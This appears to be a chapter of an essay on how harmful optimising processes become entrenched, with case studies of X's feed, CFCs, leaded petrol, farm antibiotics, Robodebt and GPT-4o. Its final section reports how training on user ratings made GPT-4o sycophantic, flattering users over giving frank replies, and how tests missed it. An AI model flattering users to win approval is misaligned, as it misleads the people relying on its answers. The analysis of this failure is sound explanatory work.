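The most likely explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed users more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organisations, and it promoted conservative posts somewhat more than liberal ones. Some users then followed the accounts they saw. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Users who switched the algorithm off kept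 following much the same accounts as those who left it on, and the chronological feed consists of posts from those accounts.

This could also explain an earlier result from Meta. In a study during the 2020 US election, academics working with the company moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic to a chronological feed and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, and the same test on X also found no effect, but many people took the Meta result as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence. In a 2018 experiment, people left Facebook altogether, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed, and their political polarisation fell.

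X's algorithm had no detectable effect on which party users supported, how much they disliked the other side or how satisfied they were with their lives. The shift in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents. Whether a conservative shift counts as harm depends on one's politics, but a feed that favoured liberal posts could have a similar lasting effect.

The main weakness is that no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The effects of switching it on and off were measured in different people, and those who had already chosen the chronological feed may respond differently, for example because they have a stronger wish for control. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained, but they could not adjust for personality. A clearer test would be to switch the algorithm on for one group and later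 switch it off for a random half of them. The study also relied mostly on participants to report whether they had kept to their assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so all or most of the time. It covered active users of one platform, X, in one summer, and the company may have changed the algorithm during the study.

Restoring the earlier state would here mean removing accounts from people's lists. The users chose those accounts themselves, and many would probably object.

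### CFCs and the ozone layer

The ozone layer is a case where stopping the process and restoring what was damaged both work. Around 1930, manufacturers began selling gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, for refrigerators, and later used them in spray cans, foams and solvents. CFCs are cheap, do not burn and are barely toxic. They are also stable enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

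The optimiser was the market for CFCs. Producers looked for new uses, customers chose the cheapest chemical that worked, and prices didn't include the damage to the ozone layer. The market also tended to recover from interference. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but by the mid-1980s growth in other uses had made up for much of the lost demand.

CFCs had been on sale for more than 40 years when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that they could destroy ozone. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments ended nearly all production, by 1996 in those countries and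 by 2010 in the rest. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

Stopping CFC production was unusually easy. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few producers to supervise. The largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. Refrigerators and spray cans worked nearly as well with other substances, so few customers had to give anything up.

Governments still had to watch for renewed emissions. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main ozone-depleting gases, had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. Monitoring stations could detect production that no company had declared because they measure the gas in the air.

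Restoring the ozone layer takes much longer than stopping CFC production, but the layer needs no separate repair. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone from oxygen, so the layer rebuilds itself without hysteresis as the chlorine disappears. CFC-11 lasts about 52 years in the atmosphere on average and CFC-12 about 100, so roughly 38% of the CFC-11 and 61% of the CFC-12 would remain 50 years after the last release. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the agreement.

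The replacements, hydrofluorocarbons, spare the ozone layer because they contain no chlorine, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the Protocol to reduce them as well. The ozone layer's recovery will also not undo the skin cancers that people developed because of the extra ultraviolet light.

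## How a harmful process gains people who defend it

Governments found CFC production easy to stop partly because the largest producer could expect to sell the replacements. Most harmful processes don't give their producers a replacement to sell. Once a process has run for a while, some people depend on it, and they may keep it going even when everyone can see the harm and engineers know how to end it.

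A harmful process can gain defenders without planning to. Suppose a video site's feed, which is retrained daily and promotes whatever people watch, starts to promote videos of people gambling. The site pays the makers of popular videos, so some gamblers begin to earn money. In the first month, they would lose little if the feed changed. Over the next three years they leave other jobs, rent studios and hire editors, so they would lose more. They also get to know one another and form an association. When a regulator proposes to restrict gambling videos, the association hires a lawyer and collects signatures, and the proposal fails.

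Selection also makes such defenders common, much as weeding made barnyard grass look like rice. Suppose 100 harmful processes begin in the same year, and half happen to give somebody an income and so a reason to defend them. Each year people remove 20% of the processes without defenders but only 5% of those with them. After ten years, about 30 processes with defenders and 5 without them remain. The share with defenders rises from half to roughly 85%, even if no process does anything to gain them.

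Most research on this subject concerns government policies such as tariffs and pensions, which are not optimisers, but the reasoning still applies because it is about how people adapt to a source of income or convenience. If anything, a market or a feed is easier to defend than a subsidy that needs regular renewal, because the market or feed continues unless somebody acts to stop it.

### Earners, users and officials

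The people who defend a harmful process have different things to lose. Those who earn money from it would lose income if it ended, but they can usually put a figure on that loss, and compensation may satisfy them.

Users have built habits around the process and often outnumber the people who earn money from it. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993), a review of research on how policies change later politics ("policy feedback"), gives the example of American suburbs. Housing and transport policies after the Second World War encouraged people to buy homes far from their work. Once millions had done so, politicians had fewer options even on energy and school desegregation. These homeowners will resist a change that makes the drive to work unaffordable, though many would not call themselves defenders of anything. A good substitute and time to get used to it may help them more than money.

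Officials defend a process when their targets depend on it. If a tax office meets its savings target by sending automated demands, its manager will miss the target when the demands stop. Officials don't need to organise, because they already hold positions of influence and often produce the figures others use to judge the process. They may also want to enlarge a programme they run. Martha Derthick documented how administrators of Social Security, the American public pension, pressed for its expansion. Pierson, however, considered the evidence for feedback through officials weaker than the evidence for the other kinds of feedback he reviewed.

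Companies earned money from leaded petrol and livestock antibiotics, users of the chatbot model GPT-4o were attached to it, and Australian officials were counting on savings from the welfare-debt scheme Robodebt.

### Why a small group can outweigh a large one

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few people with a lot at stake often defeat many people with a little. Suppose a process costs the public €100 million a year, or €10 for each of 10 million people, and earns €40 million for 400 firms, or €100,000 each. Taking part in politics, for example by travelling to hearings or contributing to a lobbyist's fee, costs €500. That is 50 times what each person loses in a year, but only half a percent of what each firm gains. So only the firms act, and the process continues even though it costs €60 million a year more than it earns.

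People in a large group also have a reason to leave the work to others, since they will benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they helped. Counting one year's loss, even for someone who loses €1,000 a year, it is worth spending €500 only if that raises the chance of success by at least 50 percentage points. For a firm with €100,000 at stake, half a point is enough. One of 400 firms could plausibly have that much effect, but one person among 10 million can hardly expect to change the outcome.

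Some large groups overcome this by offering members a benefit that outsiders can't get. A policy may supply that benefit, as Pierson's examples show. In countries where trade unions administered unemployment insurance, workers had a personal reason to join a union, and membership rose quickly. Gaps in public health insurance for older Americans let the lobby group now known as AARP attract members by selling them private cover.

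### Why removal is harder than prevention

Olson's argument explains why the firms win, but not why an existing process should be harder to remove than a proposed one is to block. If 400 firms can organise to keep a subsidy, they could presumably have organised to get it. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, working paper 1995, published 1999) raises this objection to the usual account of interest groups and answers it with a model in which a subsidy changes how much the firm is willing to pay to keep it.

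Suppose a firm earns 10 a year outside an industry. Inside the industry, it would earn 14 with a subsidy and 6 without, and moving in either direction costs 3. Before the firm moves, the subsidy is worth 14 − 3 − 10 = 1 to it. After the move, the firm has already spent the 3 it cost to get in. If it lost the subsidy, it would pay another 3 to leave and then earn 10, which gives it 7. The subsidy is therefore worth 14 − 7 = 7. The value has risen by 6, which is twice the cost of moving, because the firm no longer has to pay to enter and would now have to pay to leave. (If it could earn 8 inside without the subsidy, it would stay, and the subsidy would be worth 6.)

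Coate and Morris then add a politician who cares about public wealth and contributions from the firm. Suppose the subsidy costs the public 10, and the politician will accept a loss of 3 to society as a whole for every 1 the firm contributes.

| Where the firm is | Society's total without the subsidy | Society's total with it | Contribution the politician wants | Most the firm would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
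| Outside the industry | 10 | 14 − 3 − 10 = 1 | 9/3 = 3 | 1 |
| Inside the industry | 10 − 3 = 7 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 3/3 = 1 | 7 |

The politician will not introduce the subsidy but will keep one that a predecessor introduced. Only the firm's location has changed, while everyone's character and opinions are the same as before.

Voters who understand this may reject a temporary measure that would do some good. Suppose the subsidy also brought the public a benefit of 15, but only in the first year. If it ended after that year, the benefit would justify its cost of 10. But if voters expect it to last two years, they will compare the benefit of 15 with a cost of 20 and vote against it.

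The result depends on the public being unable to organise. Coate and Morris acknowledge that if citizens could also make offers to the politician, policies that reduce total wealth would not survive. In the model, the effect is stronger where people have made larger investments they cannot recover, and it disappears if moving costs nothing.

*Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud, 2007) argues that investments of this kind may also explain why governments give so much support to failing industries. When a growing industry wins a subsidy, new firms enter and compete the gain away. Nobody builds a new plant in a declining industry, so the existing firms keep the gain and have more reason to lobby for it. A harmful industry may therefore defend itself hardest when it is shrinking.

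### Defenders who no longer profit

People may defend a process that no longer benefits them. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and licence holders earn €10,000 a year more than they would in a similar job. At an interest rate of 5%, a buyer will pay up to €200,000 for a licence. The first holder, who got it free, can sell it and keep the whole gain. The buyer's extra €10,000 a year only covers the interest on the purchase, so the buyer is no better off than in a similar job. But if the city lifted the limit, the buyer would lose €200,000.

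Tullock's *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) used this mechanism to explain why many programmes do not seem to help the industries they were apparently meant for, even though ending them would cause large losses. Coate and Morris's firm spends money on moving, whereas the taxi driver spends it on the privilege itself. Removing the privilege therefore looks unfair as well as expensive, because the loss falls on people who paid full price for it, often with borrowed money, after those who gained have left.

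New York's taxi licences, called medallions, became the standard example. One sold for $1.26 million, according to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. *The unintended consequences of Uber*, a newspaper column (Troy Messenger), points out that most owners had bought their medallions, so their profits were only paying off the purchase. Kay (2004), in *nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, doubted that a city could phase out such a scheme gradually, because few people would buy a licence that was certain to lose its value. Existing operators could therefore suffer large losses while passengers saw few extra taxis.

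### When nobody knows who would gain

A process can also survive because the people who would benefit from its removal don't know that they would. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show how this uncertainty can lead a majority to vote against a change that would help most voters, even though everyone reasons correctly.

Suppose 60 out of 100 people would each gain €20 from a reform, and the other 40 would each lose €20. Forty of the winners already work in an industry that will grow, so they know they will gain. The remaining 60 people work in an industry that will shrink. Twenty of them will gain by moving to a new job, but nobody can tell in advance which 20. Each of the 60 therefore has a one-in-three chance of gaining €20 and a two-in-three chance of losing €20, an average loss of about €6.70. All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails.

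Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a bad reform, but they then find out how it affects them and can repeal it. When they reject a good reform, they learn nothing new and will probably reject it again, so over time uncertainty favours whatever is already in place.

Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. In each case, business opposed the reform, an authoritarian government imposed it anyway, and business then became its strongest defender. This pattern fits their model, but there is a simpler explanation that also fits, which is that firms adapted to the new rules and then had investments to protect. Antonio Ciccone made a similar point in a comment that shares their title, *Resistance to Reform* (2004). A reform encourages people to move into the activities it benefits, and those who move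 will then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they fully known its results.

### When each user makes the process more useful

Users can lock in a process without lobbying for it or even liking it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. A messaging service, for example, is more useful to someone when more of their friends use it.

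Suppose people choose between two services, A and B, one after another. Half of them prefer A by 5 points and half prefer B by 5 points, but every existing user makes a service worth another 0.1 points. While the services are about the same size, each newcomer picks the one they prefer. Because people arrive in random order, one service will eventually be more than 50 users ahead, after about 2,600 arrivals on average. If that service is A, its lead is now worth more than 5 points, so even people who prefer B choose A, and the lead grows with every arrival.

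The lead also makes intervention harder. At the start, a tax on A of slightly over 5 points would have sent everyone to B. Once A is 1,000 users ahead, the tax would have to exceed 95 points to change anyone's choice. Half the users may still wish they were on B, but they would go there only if the others did.

In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, this permanence also depends on the benefit from extra users. If each new user made a service less attractive, for instance by slowing it down, neither service could gain a permanent lead. Pierson lists four conditions that Arthur identified as favouring lock-in: high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, advantages from doing what others do, and a wish to back the eventual winner. He argues that public policies often meet these conditions too. Lock-in is a problem only if people are missing something better,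 as FindLaw's entry on path dependence stresses. This can be hard to prove when the alternative never grew.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All these mechanisms take time, which matters when a harm is slow to appear. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what became known as the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. In his book, he wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

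Suppose removing a process costs €1 million at first, and the cost rises by 30% a year as people come to depend on it. If people notice the harm after two years, removal costs about €1.7 million, but if they notice it after ten, it costs almost €14 million. Visibility and correctability are separate properties, but a harm that stays hidden long enough may stop being correctable because nobody will pay to remove the process.

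Defenders can also lengthen the delay. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that people who profit from a fishery or other natural resource press for the most optimistic reading of the evidence when nobody knows how much they can safely take. For example, if scientists estimate that a fish stock is between 200,000 and 600,000 tonnes, the fleet can ask for a quota based on the higher figure without hiding or inventing anything.

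The same article disputes the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma. It finds that rich democracies have had remarkable success in reducing environmental and safety risks over several decades, even though the industries concerned resisted. Advocates of control often lost at first. But as a harmful activity grew, it became harder to dismiss, and engineers found cheaper ways to control it. Car makers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone began to control their exhaust.

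This is partly because a new technology often causes harm in a familiar way. People could know that smoke was bad for the lungs without foreseeing everything cars would do to society. The article also warns that this pattern counts as success only if the advocates of control win before a fish stock collapses or a species dies out.

Collingridge thought people could do something about the dilemma. Genus and Stirling list his suggestions, which include keeping several technologies available, making systems less sensitive to mistakes and managing entrenchment directly. For example, a system of many small units leaves people with more choices than one that relies on a few large, specialised plants.

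### Tests of policy feedback

Pierson's best evidence that past policies restrict later ones is a comparison of American and British pensions in the 1980s. In the American system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. A worker who pays $3,000 a year into this system and also had to save for a private pension would be paying for two retirements at once. This made full privatisation politically unthinkable under Ronald Reagan. Britain did not yet have a mature pension scheme tied to earnings, and Margaret Thatcher's government could shift much more towards private pensions. The two countries also differed in many other ways, including how much power their governments had to pass laws.

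Pierson admitted that examples like this could not show how common feedback was. Later researchers compared people a policy reached with people it did not. In Uruguay, Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito found that people who received payments from a temporary anti-poverty programme supported the government more than a comparison group did, even after the programme ended. In the United States, Morgan and Campbell studied a 2003 reform under which private insurers covered older people's prescription drugs. People who used these insurers became no keener on market-based reforms than those who did not.

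Jacobs and Mettler reach a similarly mixed conclusion in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, their work on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. They argue that policies do not always produce feedback and that other influences on public opinion can cancel it out.

Some policies have created opponents. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the United States passed regulations that applied to many industries at once. According to David Vogel, whom Pierson cites, this made executives in different industries aware of their common interests. They founded or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce, which could then call on members across the economy. Soroka and Wlezien found a quieter form of opposition in the United States, Britain and Canada, where the public tends to want less spending after a government has increased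 it.

A harmful process tends to gain defenders, but this depends on circumstances, because it can provoke opposition in the same ways. The tests also measured mostly opinions, but a harmful process can survive among people who dislike it if the few who defend it are better organised.

### How the same mechanism protects good policies

These arguments also apply to processes that aren't harmful. Mons and colleagues found that smoking bans became more popular in France, Germany and the Netherlands after those countries banned smoking in public places. Companies that had invested in replacements for CFCs had a reason to want the ban on CFCs to last. Coate and Morris suggest that foreign lenders can use this effect. If a lender requires a country to open up to trade for a few years, firms may invest in exporting and then defend the reform after the loan ends.

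A rule that made every established policy easy to abolish would therefore remove protections along with harms. It would have made both the subsidy in Coate and Morris's example and the Montreal Protocol easier to end.

### When defenders lose

The most direct response to the problem Olson describes is to pay the firms that defend the process to stop it. In his example, the process costs the public €100 million a year and earns the firms €40 million. If the public paid the firms €50 million a year to stop, or €5 a person, the firms would be €10 million better off and the public €50 million better off. But a government has to raise the money through taxes, new firms may start the harmful activity to claim it, and voters may object to rewarding people for causing harm.

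Dublin tried something like a buyout for taxis. During a severe shortage, Kay reports, the authorities gave new licences to existing operators, who could then sell them to newcomers. This compensated the operators for the competition the new licences created. Kay thought it reduced the problem without ending it. In 2000 the Irish High Court ruled that the government could not reserve new licences for existing holders, and the government then removed the limit on licence numbers.

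Courts can defeat a constituency because a judge decides whether somebody has broken the law, and the number of organised supporters on each side should not affect that decision. Class actions can also give lawyers a reason to sue. A lawyer who brings one over the €100 million in Olson's example and will keep a quarter of any award has €25 million at stake, far more than any of the 400 firms. The renters' cases over RealPage's software worked this way. Lawsuits fail when the harm is legal, as it may be when separate pricing programs learn to charge more.

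Victims can defend themselves if the harm is concentrated. If the same €100 million loss fell on 1,000 people, each would lose €100,000, as much as each firm gains, and the victims would outnumber the firms. A sugar tariff, for instance, costs each household very little, but a confectionery maker may lose enough to justify hiring its own lobbyist.

Substitutes weaken a constituency by reducing what its members would lose if the process ended. If Coate and Morris's firm could earn 13 outside the industry instead of 10, the subsidy would be worth 4 to it after the move, not 7. A substitute helps users only if it does what they relied on the old process for and they can switch without losing contact with everyone else.

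A rival industry can also succeed where reformers have failed. Kay wrote in 2004 that New York could not deregulate its taxis because that would wipe out the savings of owner-drivers. Uber and similar companies then took much of the taxis' business even though the city had not abolished medallions. By 2015 the medallion market had nearly collapsed and lenders were foreclosing on many loans, according to Living Economics, an educational website. The owners suffered the losses that had made reform seem impossible, and cities now had new companies with their own drivers and passengers to defend them.

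## Four cases of entrenchment, from leaded petrol to GPT-4o

The owners of New York's taxi medallions were defeated within a few years of Uber's arrival, but defenders of other established arrangements have resisted change for much longer. Drivers in at least one country could still buy leaded petrol almost 97 years after the additive killed workers at the plants that made it. European farmers were still feeding antibiotics to healthy animals 36 years after a British committee warned about the practice. An Australian government department and the users of GPT-4o resisted for shorter periods, partly because a single decision by a court or a company could end what they were defending. All four cases are well known because people fought over them, so they show how defenders delay change but not how often they do.

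### Leaded petrol

Petrol that ignites too early makes an engine knock and lose power. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead prevented this. Car makers could then build engines that got more power from the same fuel. Ethanol also stopped the knocking, but General Motors could patent the use of lead. In 1924 it formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey to sell the additive.

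The optimiser was the fuel market. Drivers paid extra for power, so a refiner that sold weaker petrol lost customers to one that added lead. The price of petrol did not include the harm from lead in the exhaust. By the late 1930s refiners were adding lead to about 90% of American petrol.

People noticed the danger of leaded petrol almost at once. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after suffering delusions and convulsions, and dozens more fell ill. Workers had also died at plants in Ohio and elsewhere in New Jersey. New York City and several other places banned the fuel, and Ethyl suspended sales shortly before the US Surgeon General held a public hearing on 20 May 1925.

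The hearing dealt with two harms. Concentrated tetraethyl lead had plainly killed factory workers, and the manufacturers could prevent further deaths with better ventilation and handling. Nobody had yet observed the other harm, the slow poisoning of everyone who breathed exhaust fumes. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that year that it would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Henderson was describing the dilemma that Collingridge set out 55 years later.

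The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to examine 252 drivers, garage workers and others in Ohio. It reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider use or longer exposure might give a different result, and asked the government to continue the research. Sales resumed that year, and Congress never funded the research.

The industry paid for the research instead. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont. For about four decades it produced most of the American research on lead and health. Kehoe argued that everyone takes in some lead naturally, that the body excretes it, and that it does no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. To find the natural level, he tested Mexican villagers who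 lived far from traffic and found lead in them too. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so their lead levels were a poor guide to natural ones.

In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, ordered a refiner of lead-free petrol to stop suggesting that leaded petrol was dangerous. The order closed off one of the few ways the market might have corrected itself, which was for rival refiners to advertise that their petrol contained no lead.

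The missing comparison came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was measuring traces of lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples, so he built one of the first ultra-clean laboratories. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would without pollution. Four years later he and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's ice and snow had increased more than 200-fold between 800 BC and 1965, with the steepest rise after 1940. Kehoe's typical levels were therefore not natural. Patterson lost research funding from the oil industry's trade association and from the US Public Health Service.

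The decisive change came from the car industry. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to sharply cut exhaust pollutants other than lead, and they did so by fitting catalytic converters to most cars from the 1975 model year. Lead ruins converters, so General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed petrol without the additive it had introduced. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made large filling stations offer unleaded petrol from 1974 and limited lead in petrol on health grounds. Ethyl challenged those limits in court and lost in 1976.

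The fall in lead use then provided the evidence that Kehoe's supporters had said was missing. Joseph Annest and colleagues found that the average American's blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in lead used in petrol. The EPA cut the permitted amount by about 90% in the mid-1980s, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

Producers kept selling the additive elsewhere. As late as 2002 nearly all low- and middle-income countries still used leaded petrol, according to the UN Environment Programme. In 2010 Innospec, the last large manufacturer of the additive, pleaded guilty in American and British courts to charges over bribes, some of which it had paid to Indonesian officials so that Indonesia would keep buying the additive. This fits Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's argument that a shrinking industry has more reason to fight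 for its position. Algeria's filling stations, the last to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small propeller aircraft still use leaded fuel.

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 each. The figure applies earlier studies of lead and intelligence to a whole population, and it includes lead from paint and pipes, though the paper attributes most of the pattern to petrol. Ending sales of leaded petrol cleaned the air fairly quickly, but it cannot restore what those people lost as children, and much of the lead is still in the soil beside old roads.

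### Antibiotics that make animals grow

Around 1950, scientists at the American drug company Lederle found that chicks grew faster when their feed contained traces of an antibiotic. The United States and Britain soon let farmers add small doses to feed without a prescription. The optimiser was the market for meat. A farmer whose pigs reached slaughter weight a few days early spent less on feed and could charge less, so competitors had to do the same. Small doses given to healthy animals for most of their lives also favoured resistant bacteria.

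British scientists traced antibiotic-resistant *Salmonella* from calves to people in the 1960s. The government asked a committee under the zoologist Michael Swann to investigate, and in November 1969 it advised that farmers should not promote animals' growth with antibiotics that doctors also relied on. Britain restricted this use of penicillin and the tetracyclines in 1971.

Farmers and drug companies could work around the new rules in two ways. Vets could still prescribe the same drugs in feed to prevent disease, often for a whole herd. Companies could also sell other antibiotics to promote growth, as long as doctors did not use them. One of these was avoparcin, which is so closely related to the hospital drug vancomycin that bacteria resistant to one usually resist the other. The market recovered from the new rules without anyone planning it beyond looking for a product that was still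 legal.

In the United States, a trade group for makers of animal drugs paid for an experiment whose findings went against its members' interests. Stuart Levy, a microbiologist at Tufts University, and his colleagues added tetracycline to the feed of chickens on one farm. Within six months, nearly a third of the weekly stool samples from people living on the farm contained mostly tetracycline-resistant bacteria, compared with about 7% of samples from their neighbours. Levy's team published the result in 1976, and the next year the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to end the use of penicillin and most uses of tetracyclines in feed.

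Members of Congress who controlled the FDA's budget told it to wait for more research. Farm groups and drug companies asked for proof that antibiotics on farms made patients ill, which was very hard to provide. Tracing one patient's infection to a farm would mean following a bacterium, or a gene that can move between bacteria, through meat, water or farm workers, perhaps over several years. The FDA never held the hearings it had proposed, and in 2011 it formally withdrew the proposals.

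European countries acted sooner, though one at a time. Sweden banned growth-promoting antibiotics in 1986 after its farmers' federation asked for a ban, because farmers feared losing customers' trust. The European Union banned avoparcin in 1997 and four more drugs in 1999. Pfizer, which made one of the four, challenged the ban in court, and in 2002 the judges ruled that the authorities could act before the science was complete. The EU ended the use of the remaining growth promoters in January 2006.

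The defenders may have been protecting very little by then. Graham, Boland and Silbergeld (2007) analysed trials in which the American poultry company Perdue had raised about seven million chickens with and without the drugs. The birds grew slightly better with antibiotics, but the drugs cost just under one cent per chicken more than the extra growth was worth. Results from one company's chickens may not apply to pigs. In Denmark, newly weaned piglets had more diarrhoea for a time after farmers stopped using growth promoters. An ordinary farmer could not run a trial on millions of animals, and might reasonably keep paying for a drug that had worked for the previous generation.

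The FDA eventually asked drug companies to give up growth promotion voluntarily, and they agreed. Since January 2017, American farmers have not been allowed to use medically important antibiotics for growth, and they have needed a vet's authorisation to put them in feed or water. According to the FDA, sales of these drugs for farm animals fell from 9.7 million kilograms in 2015 to 5.6 million in 2017, but were back up to 6.1 million by 2023. Farmers may still use many of the drugs to prevent disease, and may still promote growth with antibiotics that doctors do not prescribe.

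After the EU's ban, Dutch vets prescribed more antibiotics for the remaining uses, and total use hardly fell. The government then set targets for overall use, and sales fell by more than half between 2009 and 2014. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many deaths from resistant infections result from antibiotic use on farms, because the antibiotics that hospitals and family doctors prescribe also select for resistance.

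### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. The optimiser was a savings target together with the department that pursued it. The scheme's central calculation was a fixed formula, which could not have restored itself if somebody had removed it.

barnoldlaw (2023), in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, reproduces the overview of the official inquiry, according to which the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from 866,857 possible overpayments. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year and often asked employers for payslips. The automated system could send 20,000 letters in a week. It compared people's reported income with tax records, and if they could not supply details of their pay, it divided their income for the year evenly between fortnights.

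Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging could create a debt where none existed. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while claiming benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Their average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the formula gives an overpayment of A$400 in each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,200 in total, when the true overpayment is zero. Using annual averages avoided much of the expense of checking each fortnight's earnings, but it also made the method wrong for people with irregular work, who are common among those claiming benefits.

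The scheme began in July 2015, and by the end of 2016 people who had received the letters, their lawyers and newspapers were criticising it heavily. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average did not prove a debt and that the department had to find better evidence. He ruled the same way in several other cases. The department did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, and each ruling settled only the debt of the person who had appealed. The system kept sending letters to other people, though those who objected persistently enough could get their debts overturned.

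The department responded to criticism by changing its letters and online forms, but kept the averaging. Ending it would have left a gap in a budget that already counted the savings.

In 2014, before the scheme started, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be a lawful way to establish debts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people whom the later inquiry had referred to the Commission. It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department in 2015, during preparation of the proposal for a Cabinet committee. A second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, during an investigation in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because it did not have enough evidence that a criminal court would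 accept.

The Ombudsman's investigation should have been an independent check, but he depended on the department for information. The inquiry found, in passages of its report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other official bodies had not effectively hindered the scheme.

A court case ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid represented Deanna Amato, a local government worker with a disputed debt, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averages. Mortgage Business reported that the scheme had by then raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. APRA (2024) records that the government decided in 2020 to reduce all debts based on averaging to zero, and that the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised that June.

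A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It linked at least three suicides to the scheme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. A 2020 class action settlement had included A$112 million in compensation, as well as refunds and cancelled debts. The inquiry uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. That would bring its total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, which is more than the scheme was supposed to save, though much of it was money the government had never had a right to collect.

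Many of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern information that somebody already had but did not reach the people who could act on it. The commission recommended that officials include with new proposals any legal advice about the need for new legislation, and that they finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. It also called for important tribunal rulings to be published, a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, and better ways for frontline staff to report problems.

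### GPT-4o and the pursuit of approval

GPT-4o is an AI model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and used as the default in its chatbot, ChatGPT, for 451 days. The weak optimiser in this case is the pursuit of approval ratings, in which a company trains a model towards replies that users rate highly, releases it and collects more ratings. That process has no representation of anyone, whereas GPT-4o is capable enough to discuss the people overseeing it and help someone plan around them.

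OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this went wrong. During training, OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For an update in April 2025, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

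Changing the weights on the reward signals can reverse a model's behaviour, even when the replies and their scores on each signal stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings count for a fifth of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for half, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5, and training will move the model towards flattery.

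OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to trust the users. The check measured much the same thing the process was already optimising, as when the health score's predictions matched the bills.

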